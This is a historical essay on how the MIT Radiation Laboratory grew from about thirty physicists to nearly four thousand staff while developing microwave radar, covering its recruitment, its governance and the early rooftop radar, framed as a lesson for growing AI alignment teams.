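# How the MIT Radiation Laboratory grew from about thirty physicists to nearly four thousand people, and what that shows about growing AI alignment teams

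## The laboratory, its task and its growth in numbers

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar for the Allies from November 1940 to the end of 1945, and in that time it grew from about thirty physicists to 3,897 employees. Its director, Lee DuBridge, called it the largest wartime laboratory for radar research and the largest single enterprise of the civilian agency that funded it in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (1946). Its members developed over 100 radar systems, and according to its successor, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, industry built $1.5 billion worth of equipment to their designs. The laboratory's name disguised its work by suggesting nuclear physics, the subject of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory of the same name at Berkeley. In 1940, few people expected nuclear physics to matter in the war.

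At each stage of this growth the people who ran the laboratory, and the people who paid for it, disagreed about what to do next:

- whether to hire engineers from industry or physicists from universities
- whether a central authority or the scientists themselves should direct the work
- whether to stop at research or follow a radar into the factory and the field
- whether to group people by the part they made or by the use of the finished radar
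- how to recruit, pay and keep several thousand people
- whether to run a permanent laboratory near the fighting or send specialists on visits

Most of these disagreements related to coherence, the degree to which separate groups work to common priorities and produce parts that fit together. Thirty people can achieve much of this just by talking to each other, but several thousand can't.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. An alignment team researches how to do this. As it grows, it has to settle whom to hire, who makes decisions and how far its work extends, as the Radiation Laboratory did.

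### How radar works, and why ten centimetres mattered

Radar is short for "radio detection and ranging". A transmitter sends out a burst of radio energy about a millionth of a second long, then stops for a few thousandths of a second while a receiver picks up any echoes. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the distance to an object is half the delay before its echo multiplied by the speed of light. The official American account, the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, gives the example of an object 1,000 yards away. Light travels 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the pulse takes about six millionths of a second to get there and back. By the end of the war, radar sets could time an echo to about a thirtieth of a millionth of a second, which fixed the distance to within 5 or 10 yards.

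A radar finds a target's direction with its antenna, which concentrates the pulses into a beam. The echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target. A narrower beam can therefore separate targets that are closer together at the same distance. The width of the beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter of the antenna. At a wavelength of ten centimetres, an antenna one metre across, about the most an aircraft's nose can hold, produces a beam roughly 6 degrees wide. At a wavelength of one and a half metres, the same antenna hardly produces a beam at all, and it would have to be fifteen metres across to get back to 6 degrees.

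Radar in 1940 worked at wavelengths of 1.5 metres or longer. Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) lists the sets then in service: Chain Home, the line of British coastal stations that warned of German bombers, at 6 to 15 metres; the American Army's long-range set at 3 metres; and the American Navy's shipborne set at 1.5 metres. These sets were good enough to warn of a raid but much worse at guiding a night fighter to a single bomber, and low-flying aircraft could fly in under their broad beams.

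British, German and American researchers all understood the advantages of shorter waves, but they couldn't generate them with enough power. The American Army's Signal Corps had tried microwaves (wavelengths of centimetres rather than metres) in the 1930s, detected ships at 3,000 feet and vehicles at 250 feet, and turned to longer waves in 1936. The best American microwave source in 1940, a tube called the klystron, produced about one watt at ten centimetres. Radar needs a lot of power because the pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. Other things equal, doubling the range takes sixteen times the power.

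In February 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, built a microwave source that produced kilowatts of power. Their cavity magnetron, about the size of a bar of soap, was a block of copper with a ring of hollows cut around a central chamber. A magnet makes the electrons in the chamber circle past the openings of the hollows, which sets up oscillations inside them, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes the air inside it sound. The size of the hollows determines the wavelength, which was about ten centimetres in Randall and Boot's device.

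### The Tizard Mission and the three projects

About four months after Randall and Boot built the magnetron, the Americans, who did not yet know it existed, set up the agency that would later fund work on it. On 12 June 1940, with France collapsing, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page plan for a civilian agency to organize weapons research. Roosevelt approved it immediately, and the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was established on 27 June. It contracted with universities and companies rather than running its own laboratories, and this arrangement continued when the NDRC became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), in mid-1941. Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968) gives reasons for putting such work in civilian hands: officers in wartime are too busy to think deeply about technical matters,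 and temporary employees can take chances that permanent ones cannot.

Karl Compton, the president of MIT, was in charge of detection devices at the NDRC. He chose Alfred Loomis to lead the work. Loomis was a lawyer and self-taught physicist who ran a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York, where he had already begun working on microwaves. His section, the Microwave Committee, included members from Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric and other large electrical firms. In the summer of 1940, he and Compton toured the Army's and Navy's radar laboratories. Compton recalled in Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the laboratory's technical series, that both services were working at longer wavelengths, so Loomis decided that the committee should work on microwaves to avoid duplicating their efforts. This was a gamble because the committee knew of no adequate source of power.

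In September a British scientific mission under Sir Henry Tizard came to Washington to trade military secrets, bringing a microwave source called the cavity magnetron. Neither American service expected to learn much about radar from the visitors. On 19 September Edward Bowen, a physicist who had worked on British airborne radar since its beginnings, showed the magnetron to members of the Microwave Committee, and on 6 October he and his hosts switched it on at a Bell laboratory in New Jersey. It produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimetres, about ten thousand times the klystron's output.

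Three projects came out of the talks between the mission and the committee:

- **Airborne interception**, a ten-centimetre radar small enough for a night fighter, which the British wanted first because the Luftwaffe had turned to bombing at night.
- **Gun-laying**, a radar accurate enough to aim anti-aircraft guns.
- **Long-range navigation**, a radio system that would let bombers find their position far from home. It became Loran, which worked at wavelengths well over a hundred metres and was the laboratory's only major project outside microwaves.

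The committee also concluded that the work needed a central laboratory of research physicists, and on 25 October the NDRC approved a contract with MIT to house one.

The laboratory got results quickly. On 4 January 1941 a radar set on the roof of an MIT building picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the river. In March an experimental set flew in a bomber and detected other aircraft. On one of those flights it also found surfaced submarines at three miles, though nobody had asked for a radar that could do this. At the end of May a rooftop prototype of the gun-laying radar followed an aeroplane automatically. According to DuBridge's account in Henney's volume, interception, the first of the three projects, mattered less in the war than the many projects that grew out of it, among them radars for hunting submarines, bombing through cloud and watching harbours. Much of the demand for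 people came from these new projects, because a radar for a patrol aircraft and a radar for a harbour have many parts in common, but each needs its own designers, tests and manufacturer.

### From thirty people to 3,897

DuBridge dated the laboratory's start to 10 November 1940, when about 15 physicists met at MIT. The National Academies' *Starting Out*, a memoir by an early member (badge number 149), puts the number at about 20 by 1 December. About 30 physicists were at work by mid-December. The later counts cover all employees.

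| Date | People | Net gain per month since the row above | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 1940 | about 30 | | |
| Mid-1941 | 225 | 30 | just over 2 |
| Start of 1942 | 450 | 38 | 6 |
| End of 1942 | 1,700 | 104 | 6 |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | 70 | 26 |

Other evidence fits these counts fairly well. DuBridge remembered recruits arriving at about one a day in the first weeks, which matches the first interval of the table. He put the staff at over 400 when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Soon afterwards he estimated that the laboratory would have to grow sixfold, to upwards of 3,000 people, which implies about 500 at the time. For the peak, DuBridge gave just under 4,000 and MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 3,500. The figure of 3,897 comes from Henry Guerlac, the historian the laboratory brought in to write its history. He finished his book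 soon after the war, but it had no publisher for decades and came out in 1987 as *Radar in World War II*.

The laboratory grew from 30 people to 3,897, a factor of 130, in 56 months. That is about seven doublings, or one every eight months on average, but the actual pace was rarely close to that. The first four doublings, to about 450 people, took a little over a year, at three to four months each. The other three took until August 1945, averaging about fourteen months each. Nearly two of those three came in 1942, and only a little more than one came after that.

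The laboratory's percentage growth was fastest in early 1941, but it added the most people in 1942, about a hundred a month. At the end of that year, at least 1,250 of its 1,700 employees, nearly three in four, had been there for less than twelve months. The true share was higher, because some of the people present in January had left. Newcomers had made up an even larger share a year earlier, when the laboratory had 450 people, but a group of that size can probably keep track of one another in a way that 1,700 people cannot. If growth was going to break the laboratory's coherence, it seems most likely to have done so in 1942.

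The laboratory's research staff grew about fortyfold, from about 30 physicists to 1,189 "staff members" in August 1945, a term the laboratory reserved for its scientists and engineers. That is a little over five doublings, at ten or eleven months each. The other 2,708 of its 3,897 employees were technicians, shop workers, clerks and others. Descriptions of the laboratory often compare its first physicists with its final payroll, which gives the impression that research grew a hundredfold. For example, the American Institute of Physics catalogue entry *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* describes growth from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people.

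The workforce as a whole did grow about a hundredfold, or about 111-fold from the 35 people that one count gives for December 1940. But the fortyfold growth in researchers is a better guide to how far a research group can expand and still work together. The larger figure mostly reflects a change in the kind of organization the laboratory was. In 1940 the physicists had almost nobody to support them, and by 1945 there were more than two other employees for each member of the research staff.

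The Radiation Laboratory was not the only radar laboratory to grow this large. *TRE Staff Lists* (Penley, 2002) reports that Britain's main radar laboratory, the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), had about 2,000 people when it moved to Malvern in 1942 and about 3,500 at the end of the war. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy reports a peak of more than 3,000 at the Signal Corps' radar laboratory in New Jersey and 600 in the radar section of the Naval Research Laboratory. TRE and the Signal Corps laboratory were government establishments with a different kind of management, so the Radiation Laboratory's size is little evidence that its own way of working was a good one. Wartime demand for radar would have pushed almost any competent laboratory towards several thousand people. The speed of its growth is more unusual, because the British and the Signal Corps had been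 building radar since the mid-1930s, while the Radiation Laboratory started from nothing.

### Space and money

The laboratory hired people faster than it could find space for them. It began in about 10,000 square feet near MIT's main corridor, plus a wooden shack on a roof. By mid-1941 it had 19,800 square feet for 225 people, less than 100 square feet each and about half of what an industrial laboratory would have needed. The wooden rooftop structures worried Cambridge fire officials, and that summer the laboratory's leaders seriously considered moving to Long Island, but they stayed. In August 1941 MIT broke ground on a permanent fireproof building, Building 24, and by early 1942 the laboratory occupied 111,000 square feet in five places, one of them a former milk company's building two blocks from campus. Spreading people across these sites made the work harder to coordinate just as hiring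 peaked.

After Pearl Harbor, MIT added four floors and a penthouse to Building 24 and put up a three-storey wooden building beside it, joined by an overpass. Building 20 followed in 1943. Its architects designed it in an afternoon, and builders put it up in about six months, using heavy timber for the frame because steel was short. By August 1945 the laboratory filled more than 400,000 square feet (DuBridge put it at half a million), forty times its original space. At 400,000 square feet, its 3,897 employees had an average of a little over 100 each, hardly more than in the crowded summer of 1941.

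The NDRC started the laboratory with a budget of $455,000. Over the whole war, MIT received $106.8 million in OSRD research contracts, which was 23 percent of OSRD's research spending and more than any other university received. The laboratory's share was roughly $100 million, slightly less than the full sum that historians often give as its budget, because about 6 percent of MIT's government contracts paid for other work. At its peak in 1945, the laboratory was spending close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, or about as much as its original budget every three or four days.

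## Industrial engineers or academic physicists: choosing the site and the first recruits

By early October 1940 the Microwave Committee wanted a central laboratory for microwave radar, but it still had to decide where to put it and who should work there. The two decisions were hard to separate, because a laboratory inside an electrical company would have relied on that company's engineers, while one at a university would have attracted mostly academics.

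### Bell Laboratories or a university

Frank Jewett, a member of the NDRC and the head of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, proposed to house the work at Bell. According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, he argued that his organization had managed similar research during the First World War. Bell's engineers already knew radio engineering, which academic physicists would have to learn first, while German bombers were attacking London every night. Bell's best tube for a wavelength of 40 centimetres produced about a seventh of the magnetron's power, which put its engineers much closer to a working microwave radar than a typical physics department was. AT&T also owned a manufacturer, Western Electric, so the same company could have designed and built the radar.

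Bush, Alfred Loomis and Edward Bowles, an MIT electrical engineer who served as the committee's secretary, preferred a university. Baxter reports that the NDRC considered contracting for space at Bell but concluded that a university could more easily assemble a staff of academic scientists. That seems right, because physicists could take leave from teaching, while the radio engineers at Bell and General Electric had products to design and would soon be needed to put radar into production. Bell was also one of five companies with a member on the committee, and the other four might have been slow to share what they knew with a laboratory run by a competitor. Several corporations were interested in the work, according to Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII*, but Loomis wanted a new organization that drew on industry, the armed forces and universities together.

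The Tizard Mission recommended a large laboratory like the three that Britain already had, with scientists and engineers from both universities and industry. Its advice therefore didn't settle whether to rely on industrial engineers or academic physicists.

The first plan put the laboratory at Bolling Field, a military airfield in Washington, where the researchers would have had aircraft next door and the NDRC a short drive away. The plan ran into delays and then a legal problem. Unlike the government's aeronautics committee, the NDRC could not build or run laboratories under the order that established it, so it needed another institution to host the laboratory. One candidate was the Carnegie Institution, whose president was Bush. It could have run the laboratory at Bolling Field or at its own Department of Terrestrial Magnetism.

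In Baxter's account, MIT had three advantages over these places. It was near the sea, which the British thought important, it could get facilities at Boston's airport, and nearly twenty people there were already working on microwaves. Bowles deserves much of the credit for this group, because he had led research at MIT on radio landing aids for aircraft since 1937. Loomis's private laboratory had paid for some of the later work, and several people from MIT spent the summer of 1940 there. Bush had been MIT's vice-president until 1938 and had supervised Bowles's master's thesis. All three men who preferred a university therefore had close ties to the one they chose, just as Jewett had to Bell, but Baxter's reasons are still good.

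Karl Compton had reservations about hosting the laboratory at MIT. His NDRC division was about to recommend the contract, so accepting meant helping to send public money to his own university. He probably also worried about finding rooms quickly on a campus full of students. He agreed on 17 October but recused himself from the formal decision.

The next day the committee voted unanimously to recommend MIT. Its members included Ralph Bown of Bell Laboratories, so Bell's representative apparently accepted the choice. Industry kept a substantial part of the work, because the five companies on the committee took on developing the first components. The physicists at MIT were to assemble these into a radar and learn how to make better ones.

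### How Lawrence found the first recruits

Ernest Lawrence, also on the committee, declined to be director but agreed to help recruit. He had invented the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles. Its magnet bends their paths into circles, and a rapidly alternating voltage pushes them every half turn. By 1940 Lawrence knew most of the Americans who could build a cyclotron, because he had helped many of them build one.

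Lee DuBridge, then head of physics at the University of Rochester, was one of them. He told the historian Martin Sherwin about it in a 1983 interview, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published. Lawrence visited Rochester, told DuBridge that he ought to have a cyclotron, and searched the building with him until they found a basement storage room that would hold one. DuBridge and a colleague then spent time at Berkeley learning how to build it. Local companies provided equipment or cheap machining, and Bell Laboratories gave them two large oscillator tubes. DuBridge remembered having to raise only three or four thousand dollars. According to the museum's profile of DuBridge, the finished cyclotron produced the highest-energy proton beam in the world at the time.

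Lawrence had also helped Kenneth Bainbridge at Harvard. In the American Institute of Physics's *Interview of Kenneth Bainbridge* (1977), Bainbridge recalled that Lawrence had offered him the drawings of Berkeley's 37-inch cyclotron. Bainbridge's group built a somewhat larger cyclotron for about $55,000. The university paid nearly half and donors paid the rest. Nineteen people eventually worked on the machine.

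Bainbridge was the first physicist Lawrence recruited for radar. The museum's profile of him gives the date as September 1940, but October is more likely because the committee didn't vote for a laboratory until the middle of that month. DuBridge followed, and the NDRC appointed him director. Neither man had worked on radar. DuBridge's research was on the photoelectric effect and nuclear physics, and Bainbridge was known for measuring the masses of atoms very precisely.

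A conference then brought most of the remaining candidates to Boston. In the last days of October about 600 scientists came to discuss applied nuclear physics, which gave them an innocent reason to be in the city. Bainbridge chaired one of the sessions, according to the summary of the institute's *Oral history interview with Kenneth Bainbridge* (1991). Loomis and Bowles used the conference to arrange laboratory visits and special seminars on microwave techniques. On 30 October Loomis and Compton invited about two dozen of the physicists to lunch at the Algonquin Club. The guests signed secrecy agreements before their hosts explained what the laboratory was for. By the end of the conference the core of the staff had signed up, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

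Those who joined in the next few weeks brought others. Isidor Rabi, who studied atoms and molecules at Columbia University by passing beams of them through magnetic and radio-frequency fields, brought Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey from his circle there. Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan came from the Berkeley laboratory, where McMillan had worked on cyclotrons, nuclear physics and radiochemistry since 1934, according to the summary of the institute's interview *Edwin McMillan*. On 11 November the recruits held their first group meeting in Room 4-133 at MIT and divided the components of a radar among themselves.

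DuBridge's interview helps explain how such a group could start work so quickly. He called the physicists of the 1930s a fraternity: "There were not many of us. We all knew each other." The cyclotron groups at Rochester, Michigan, Cornell and Berkeley telephoned and wrote to one another about unpublished results. DuBridge thought this was unusual, because his friends in biology kept their findings to themselves until they were ready to publish. People with these habits needed little organization to coordinate their work, at least while there were only thirty of them. The laboratory's early coherence may therefore owe as much to relationships and habits formed in the 1930s as to anything its leaders did in 1940.

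DuBridge knew physicists through the University of Michigan's summer school as well as through cyclotrons. Lecturers and visitors there spent weeks together on quantum theory, picnics and swimming. In the summer of 1934 DuBridge and his wife rented a lakeside cottage two doors from Robert Bacher's. Bacher, who later became a professor at Cornell, visited the Radiation Laboratory around Christmas 1940 and joined it. His colleague Gerald Tape followed him from Cornell in 1942, according to the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History: Gerald F. Tape* (1991).

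Recruiters valued practical skill as well as personal acquaintance. Lee Davenport, who worked on the laboratory's anti-aircraft radar, said in a 2008 interview that he was probably chosen partly because he had built equipment, including X-ray tubes. In the Greenwich Sentinel's extract from that interview, he contrasts the "idea men" with people like himself, whose job was to turn an idea into machinery. Experimental physicists in the 1930s needed this skill because they had little money. They designed their own apparatus, made much of it in the workshop and asked companies for the rest.

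### What carried over from accelerators to radar

A cyclotron is in part a powerful radio transmitter. Its alternating voltage comes from an oscillator much like a broadcasting station's, which needs a large supply of high-voltage power. Bainbridge remembered Harvard's supply as delivering about two amperes at 20,000 volts, or 40 kilowatts. Anyone who had kept such a machine running knew how to handle high voltages, strong magnets and vacuum pumps, all of which was useful for work on magnetrons. In both devices, a magnetic field makes charged particles circle inside a vacuum. Radio-frequency power speeds up the particles in a cyclotron, while the electrons in a magnetron give up energy as radio waves. By the summer of 1941, Rabi's group at the laboratory had an improved magnetron that produced considerably more power than the one in Britain's equivalent radar.

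Experience with control circuits also carried over from cyclotrons to radar. A cyclotron works only while its alternating voltage stays in step with the circling particles, and either the voltage's frequency or the magnet can drift. Bainbridge's first graduate student, Edward Purcell, built a device that sensed the drift and adjusted the frequency to compensate. A radar magnetron's frequency also drifts, and the receiver has to follow it. Purcell later joined the Radiation Laboratory too.

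The cyclotron, however, worked at a much longer wavelength than the laboratory's radar. Bainbridge could check on his students from home by tuning an ordinary radio to ten megacycles (ten million cycles per second) and listening to the cyclotron's oscillator. That frequency corresponds to a wavelength of 30 metres, 300 times longer than the laboratory's ten centimetres. Ordinary wires carry power well at 30 metres, but at ten centimetres they lose far too much of it as radiation, so engineers have to send it through hollow metal pipes or through cables with one conductor inside another. Radar engineers called this "plumbing", but Baxter points out that electric and magnetic fields are much harder to move around corners than water is.

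Cyclotron work also did not prepare the recruits to send out a burst of power a millionth of a second long and detect its echo. Nuclear physicists had some experience with short electrical signals because they counted particles one at a time, but those signals came from a detector on the bench and did not have to share an antenna with a transmitter. The recruits did not know what a night fighter's crew needed from a radar either, and learned this mostly from Edward Bowen, who stayed on from the Tizard Mission as British liaison officer and outlined the specifications for the airborne interception set.

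### The rooftop radar and Lawson's switch

The recruits set themselves a deadline of 6 January 1941 to get a radar working. By December they had a set with two dish antennas on the roof of MIT's Building 6. One dish sent out pulses, and the other picked up the echoes from the far end of the roof, behind a wire screen that shielded it from the transmitter. They turned on the set two days early, on 4 January, and within minutes detected echoes from the Boston skyline.

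The rooftop test came eight weeks after the first group meeting and is the best early evidence that the committee had chosen the right people. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the physicists had a magnetron design from Britain, components from five companies and Bowen's years of experience with airborne radar. Engineers at Bell with the same help might have done just as well. The test does refute the worry that physicists would spend too long learning radio engineering to be of any use.

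A night fighter's nose has room for only one radar dish, so the same dish had to send and receive, with the transmitter and receiver connected to the same pipe. The receiver's first stage was a crystal detector, a small piece of silicon with a fine wire touching its surface. If a thousandth of a ten-kilowatt pulse leaked into the crystal, those ten watts would be enough to burn it out. Yet the crystal also had to detect the echo. With a dish a metre across, the echo from an aircraft three miles away is tens of trillions of times weaker than the outgoing pulse.

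The radar therefore needed a switch that would disconnect the receiver during each pulse and reconnect it almost immediately afterward. Mechanical switches are far too slow for this, because the radar would miss anything closer than 1,000 yards if reconnecting took longer than about six millionths of a second.

Jim Lawson, a young physicist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan, got around the problem in early January by putting a klystron between the antenna and the crystal. The klystron, a low-power microwave tube that the magnetron had replaced as a transmitter, amplified the incoming echoes and protected the crystal from the outgoing pulse. On 10 January the rooftop set worked with a single dish, and DuBridge telegraphed Washington, "have succeeded with one eye."

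The first attempts to detect aircraft with the radar set failed. On 7 February, the Microwave Committee was holding a gloomy meeting in Washington when the laboratory telephoned to say the set had just followed a small plane out to two and a half miles.

In March Lawson replaced the klystron with a much better switch, which the laboratory called a TR (transmit-receive) box. It was a gas-filled metal cavity with a narrow gap in the middle. Each outgoing pulse made a spark jump across the gap, which short-circuited the path to the receiver. When the pulse ended, the spark died out and the echo could pass through. Removing the klystron also reduced the noise that hid faint echoes. The laboratory installed the TR box in its test bomber around the beginning of April, and by the middle of the month the crew could detect ships at 15 miles. Alvarez later said that if the laboratory had paid people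 in proportion to their contributions to the first microwave radar, Lawson "would have earned more than half the monthly payroll."

Lawson knew radio from his hobby as an amateur operator, which he had actively pursued since his student days. Few others on the early staff had a comparable background. Jewett could reasonably have taken this as support for his proposal, since the hardest problem of the first months went to the man who most resembled a radio engineer. But the laboratory's recruiters were looking for physicists, and they got a radio expert by chance. Lawson was a nuclear physicist who had published papers on radioactive isotopes in 1939 and 1940, and Michigan had one of the cyclotron groups that DuBridge described.

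Other recruits were also hard to classify. Amateur radio had led Bainbridge to study electrical engineering at MIT before he turned to physics, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Kenneth Bainbridge*. At the laboratory he worked mainly on high-powered radar, according to a National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir. Edward Condon had moved in the other direction, from a professorship at Princeton to Westinghouse, where he worked on industrial uses of nuclear physics and then on microwave radar, according to the institute's interview *Edward Condon*.

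### Whom the network missed

In July 1941 five members of the laboratory, including Lawson, took the American night-fighter radar to England and tested it beside the British one. The two performed about equally well overall, because the American set had the stronger transmitter and the British set could detect much fainter echoes. When the visitors connected a borrowed British receiver to their own transmitter, they picked up aircraft at three times the previous range. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so tripling the range with the same transmitter means detecting echoes about 81 times fainter.

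The cause was the crystal detector. The Americans had switched from crystals to a vacuum tube after some of their crystals partly burned out in earlier tests, while the British had kept working on crystals and made better ones. After the trials the Radiation Laboratory went back to crystals and also adopted a British gas-filled tube for the switch. One would expect this from the way the laboratory had recruited, since its members knew a great deal about generating power, which every cyclotron needs, and less about receiving weak microwave signals. Receiver specialists from the radio industry might have caught the mistake sooner, although the British physicists who did better had also been working on the problem for longer.

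Recruiting through acquaintances also gave physicists from elsewhere most of the leading positions and sidelined MIT's own microwave engineers, even though having those engineers was one reason for choosing MIT. Bowles, who had helped choose the site and find the rooms, felt increasingly marginal among the physicists. In April 1942 he left to advise the Secretary of War on radar. In that role he concluded that new equipment would achieve little against submarines unless the services also reorganized how they used it. Few of the laboratory's first recruits had any experience with the military use of equipment.

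The network was also narrow in that most of the early members whose routes to the laboratory are known came from a handful of physics departments, including Harvard, Rochester, Columbia, Berkeley and Cornell. A good experimenter who worked at a college without an accelerator and had met none of these people was unlikely to get a call from Lawrence. By 1945 the staff came from sixty-nine academic institutions, but the laboratory reached well beyond its founders' friends only after it had begun to hire on a much larger scale.

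Choosing nuclear physicists also meant that the laboratory might lose them to the atomic bomb project, a risk nobody could have weighed properly in 1940. In 1943 Los Alamos needed nuclear physicists to design the bomb, and James Conant, who was overseeing the project for OSRD, telephoned DuBridge to ask for Bacher and Bainbridge. DuBridge said he hated to lose them but would not stand in their way. Both went, and Alvarez followed later. All three had served on the Radiation Laboratory's Steering Committee.

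## Central direction or a self-governing body of scientists: how decisions were taken

Once the laboratory had hundreds of people and dozens of possible projects, somebody had to decide which radars to build and which to drop. In practice the laboratory's senior scientists made most of these decisions. The Army and Navy also had a claim to decide because they would have to use the equipment, as did industry, which would have to manufacture it, and the NDRC, which was paying for it.

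### Who decided what

DuBridge directed the laboratory throughout its existence. Greenstein (1997), a colleague from later in DuBridge's career, wrote in the memoir *Lee Alvin DuBridge* that he led rather than exerted authority, listened well and could be decisive in the end. DuBridge had good reason to leave technical decisions to others. He travelled to Washington almost every week, called his own work largely administrative and claimed not to understand the complex circuits his staff designed.

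Wheeler Loomis, who was not related to Alfred Loomis of the Microwave Committee, became associate director in January 1941 and ran personnel and administration. He had headed physics at the University of Illinois since 1929 and did some of the recruiting himself. ETHW's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal* describes how Loomis hired O'Neal, an instructor at Illinois, in the spring of 1942. Isidor Rabi, also an associate director, headed research. Anyone at the laboratory, whatever their group, could bring him a technical question.

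One member summed up the two administrators: "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" A laboratory full of people with ideas needs somebody to turn down requests, and it probably helped that Loomis did this rather than DuBridge, whose enthusiasm kept the staff going. But the remark makes DuBridge sound softer than he was. Greenstein, who later worked under him at the California Institute of Technology, recalled that DuBridge could refuse a professor's request and still keep the professor's friendship.

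The Steering Committee, made up of the laboratory's directors and division heads, met every week. It reviewed the work, consulted representatives of the services and ranked the competing projects, but it let each group decide how to do its work. The committee grew with the laboratory to about twenty people, only a few of them from MIT. By 1945 it also included representatives of the NDRC and of the Research Construction Company, the model shop next door.

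The navigation group shows how much freedom this arrangement allowed. It began work in January 1941 on a plan to transmit at 30 megacycles, a wavelength of ten metres. That summer its members found that longer waves, reflected from an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, were steady enough to fix a position more than a thousand miles away, much farther than under the original plan. By September they had switched to 2 megacycles, or 150 metres. The people doing the experiments had initiated a basic change to one of the laboratory's three founding projects.

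The leaders of thirty or more groups held a larger meeting every week or two to exchange news, as DuBridge told Aaserud in *Interview of Lee DuBridge* (1986), and the laboratory kept almost no secrets from its own staff. The exception was a team working on ways to jam enemy radar, which moved to Harvard in July 1942. DuBridge thought this openness helped the laboratory succeed. People building a complete radar could take a problem to the receiver group, and the receiver group could offer them a better receiver before they knew they needed one.

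DuBridge was recalling this four decades later, and one episode suggests that the staff weren't always so well informed. In the autumn of 1943 Guyford Stever, a physicist who had spent most of the year in London as a liaison officer, gave them a full account of British radar operations. They immediately asked DuBridge why they had never heard anything as complete about American radar, as Stever told Bryant in *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever* (1993). DuBridge responded quickly, and the next week Louis Ridenour, another member of the laboratory, gave them that lecture. But by then many of the staff evidently had little idea of the programme as a whole.

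Only the senior scientists governed themselves in any strong sense. Twenty committee members would have been less than 2 percent of the scientists and engineers at the laboratory's peak, and they were not elected. When the laboratory formed its divisions in 1942, DuBridge and the existing committee picked the scientists they thought strongest and built the divisions around them.

MIT held the contract and managed buildings, security and accounts. At first its electrical engineering department also broadly supervised the work, which was convenient because Edward Bowles belonged to both the department and the Microwave Committee. But Karl Compton wrote in Henney's volume that the founders had agreed from the beginning to make the laboratory as autonomous as possible, as soon as possible. It would answer to MIT and the NDRC for its money and general direction, but would start and run its own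 projects.

The NDRC supervised the laboratory through the Microwave Committee, which became NDRC Division 14 in December 1942. The division had its own representative at the laboratory, John Trump, who according to Stever worked for the NDRC. But the division was not very independent of the laboratory. By July 1945 DuBridge and Rabi were two of the sixteen members of the supervising committee listed in Henney's volume. The laboratory also received about 65 percent of the funding for OSRD's radar programme, so the division could hardly have threatened to take the work elsewhere.

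### Freedom for the scientists or firmer control

Compton credited much of the laboratory's success to the chance its staff had to take responsibility and initiative. He was not a neutral judge, since he was MIT's president and a member of the NDRC, but there are good reasons to agree with him. Few people in the Army, the Navy or the electrical companies knew much about ten-centimetre radar in 1941, so an outside authority would have had to ask the laboratory's own physicists what was possible. Many of those physicists were used to choosing their own research, and those on leave from universities had jobs to go back to, so strict control would probably have driven some of them away.

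The services' best argument for firmer control was that each new type of radar needed trained operators, mechanics and spare parts once it left the laboratory. Greenstein notes that each of the laboratory's hundred or more types had its own training programmes, service instructions and maintenance manuals. DuBridge told Aaserud that he had started out planning to have 30 or 40 people, but that the most inventive of them kept thinking of new applications. An army might reasonably have preferred fewer types in larger numbers. It also knew where it planned to fight next, which physicists in Cambridge could only learn from officers.

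Manufacturers also had a claim to a say in decisions, because they knew better than the physicists what a factory could produce. After Pearl Harbor, some industry representatives on the Microwave Committee argued that the laboratory was already doing work that belonged to their companies.

Physicists could also get the physics wrong. Stever worked briefly in 1942 on tubes for "K-band", wavelengths of a little over a centimetre, which promised even narrower beams. He recalled that he and his colleagues learned only after starting the work that water in the air absorbs radio waves in the band they had picked, which weakens the radar's pulses and echoes. Military control would probably not have prevented the mistake, since officers would have relied on physicists for advice about absorption. A slower decision with more outside review might have prevented it.

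The services' record with microwaves is the main reason to doubt that they would have run the laboratory better. The Signal Corps had given up on microwaves in 1936. According to DuBridge, the Army and Navy laboratories were free to return to microwaves at any time after 1940, but preferred to specialize in longer waves, for which they had experience and equipment. This was sensible, and DuBridge thought the Navy's long-wave radar was very good. But this preference suggests that the services would have put fewer people on microwaves if they had made the choice.

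Britain's TRE complicates the argument for independence from government. DuBridge told Aaserud that it was organized somewhat like his own laboratory and relied mostly on university physicists, but they were civil servants. Its receivers outperformed the American ones in 1941, so working for the government evidently did not stop its scientists from doing excellent research. How managers treated the scientists may have mattered more than who employed them.

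### Radars nobody had requested

The Radiation Laboratory usually proposed equipment to the armed services before they asked for it. DuBridge later wrote that the laboratory studied the progress of the war and tried to foresee what the services would need, and that it often took strenuous "selling" to convince them. In his interview with Aaserud, he recalled that the physicists would propose, say, an airborne radar for finding submarines, and the officers would reply that they had no "military requirement" for one, meaning that no official document stated a need for it. Rabi was especially good at pounding the table and explaining to the officers how they could use it.

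The officers' rule stopped the services from spending money on devices that no unit planned to use. But it works badly for new technology, because nobody can write down a need for something they don't know is possible.

The laboratory's approach produced a system for landing aircraft in fog. In August 1941 Luis Alvarez, a physicist and pilot, watched the prototype gun-laying radar follow an aeroplane. He realized that a radar accurate enough to aim a gun at an aircraft could also guide the aircraft to a runway, with a controller on the ground telling the pilot by radio how to correct his course. Existing landing systems needed special equipment in the aircraft, and tired pilots had to interpret its readings.

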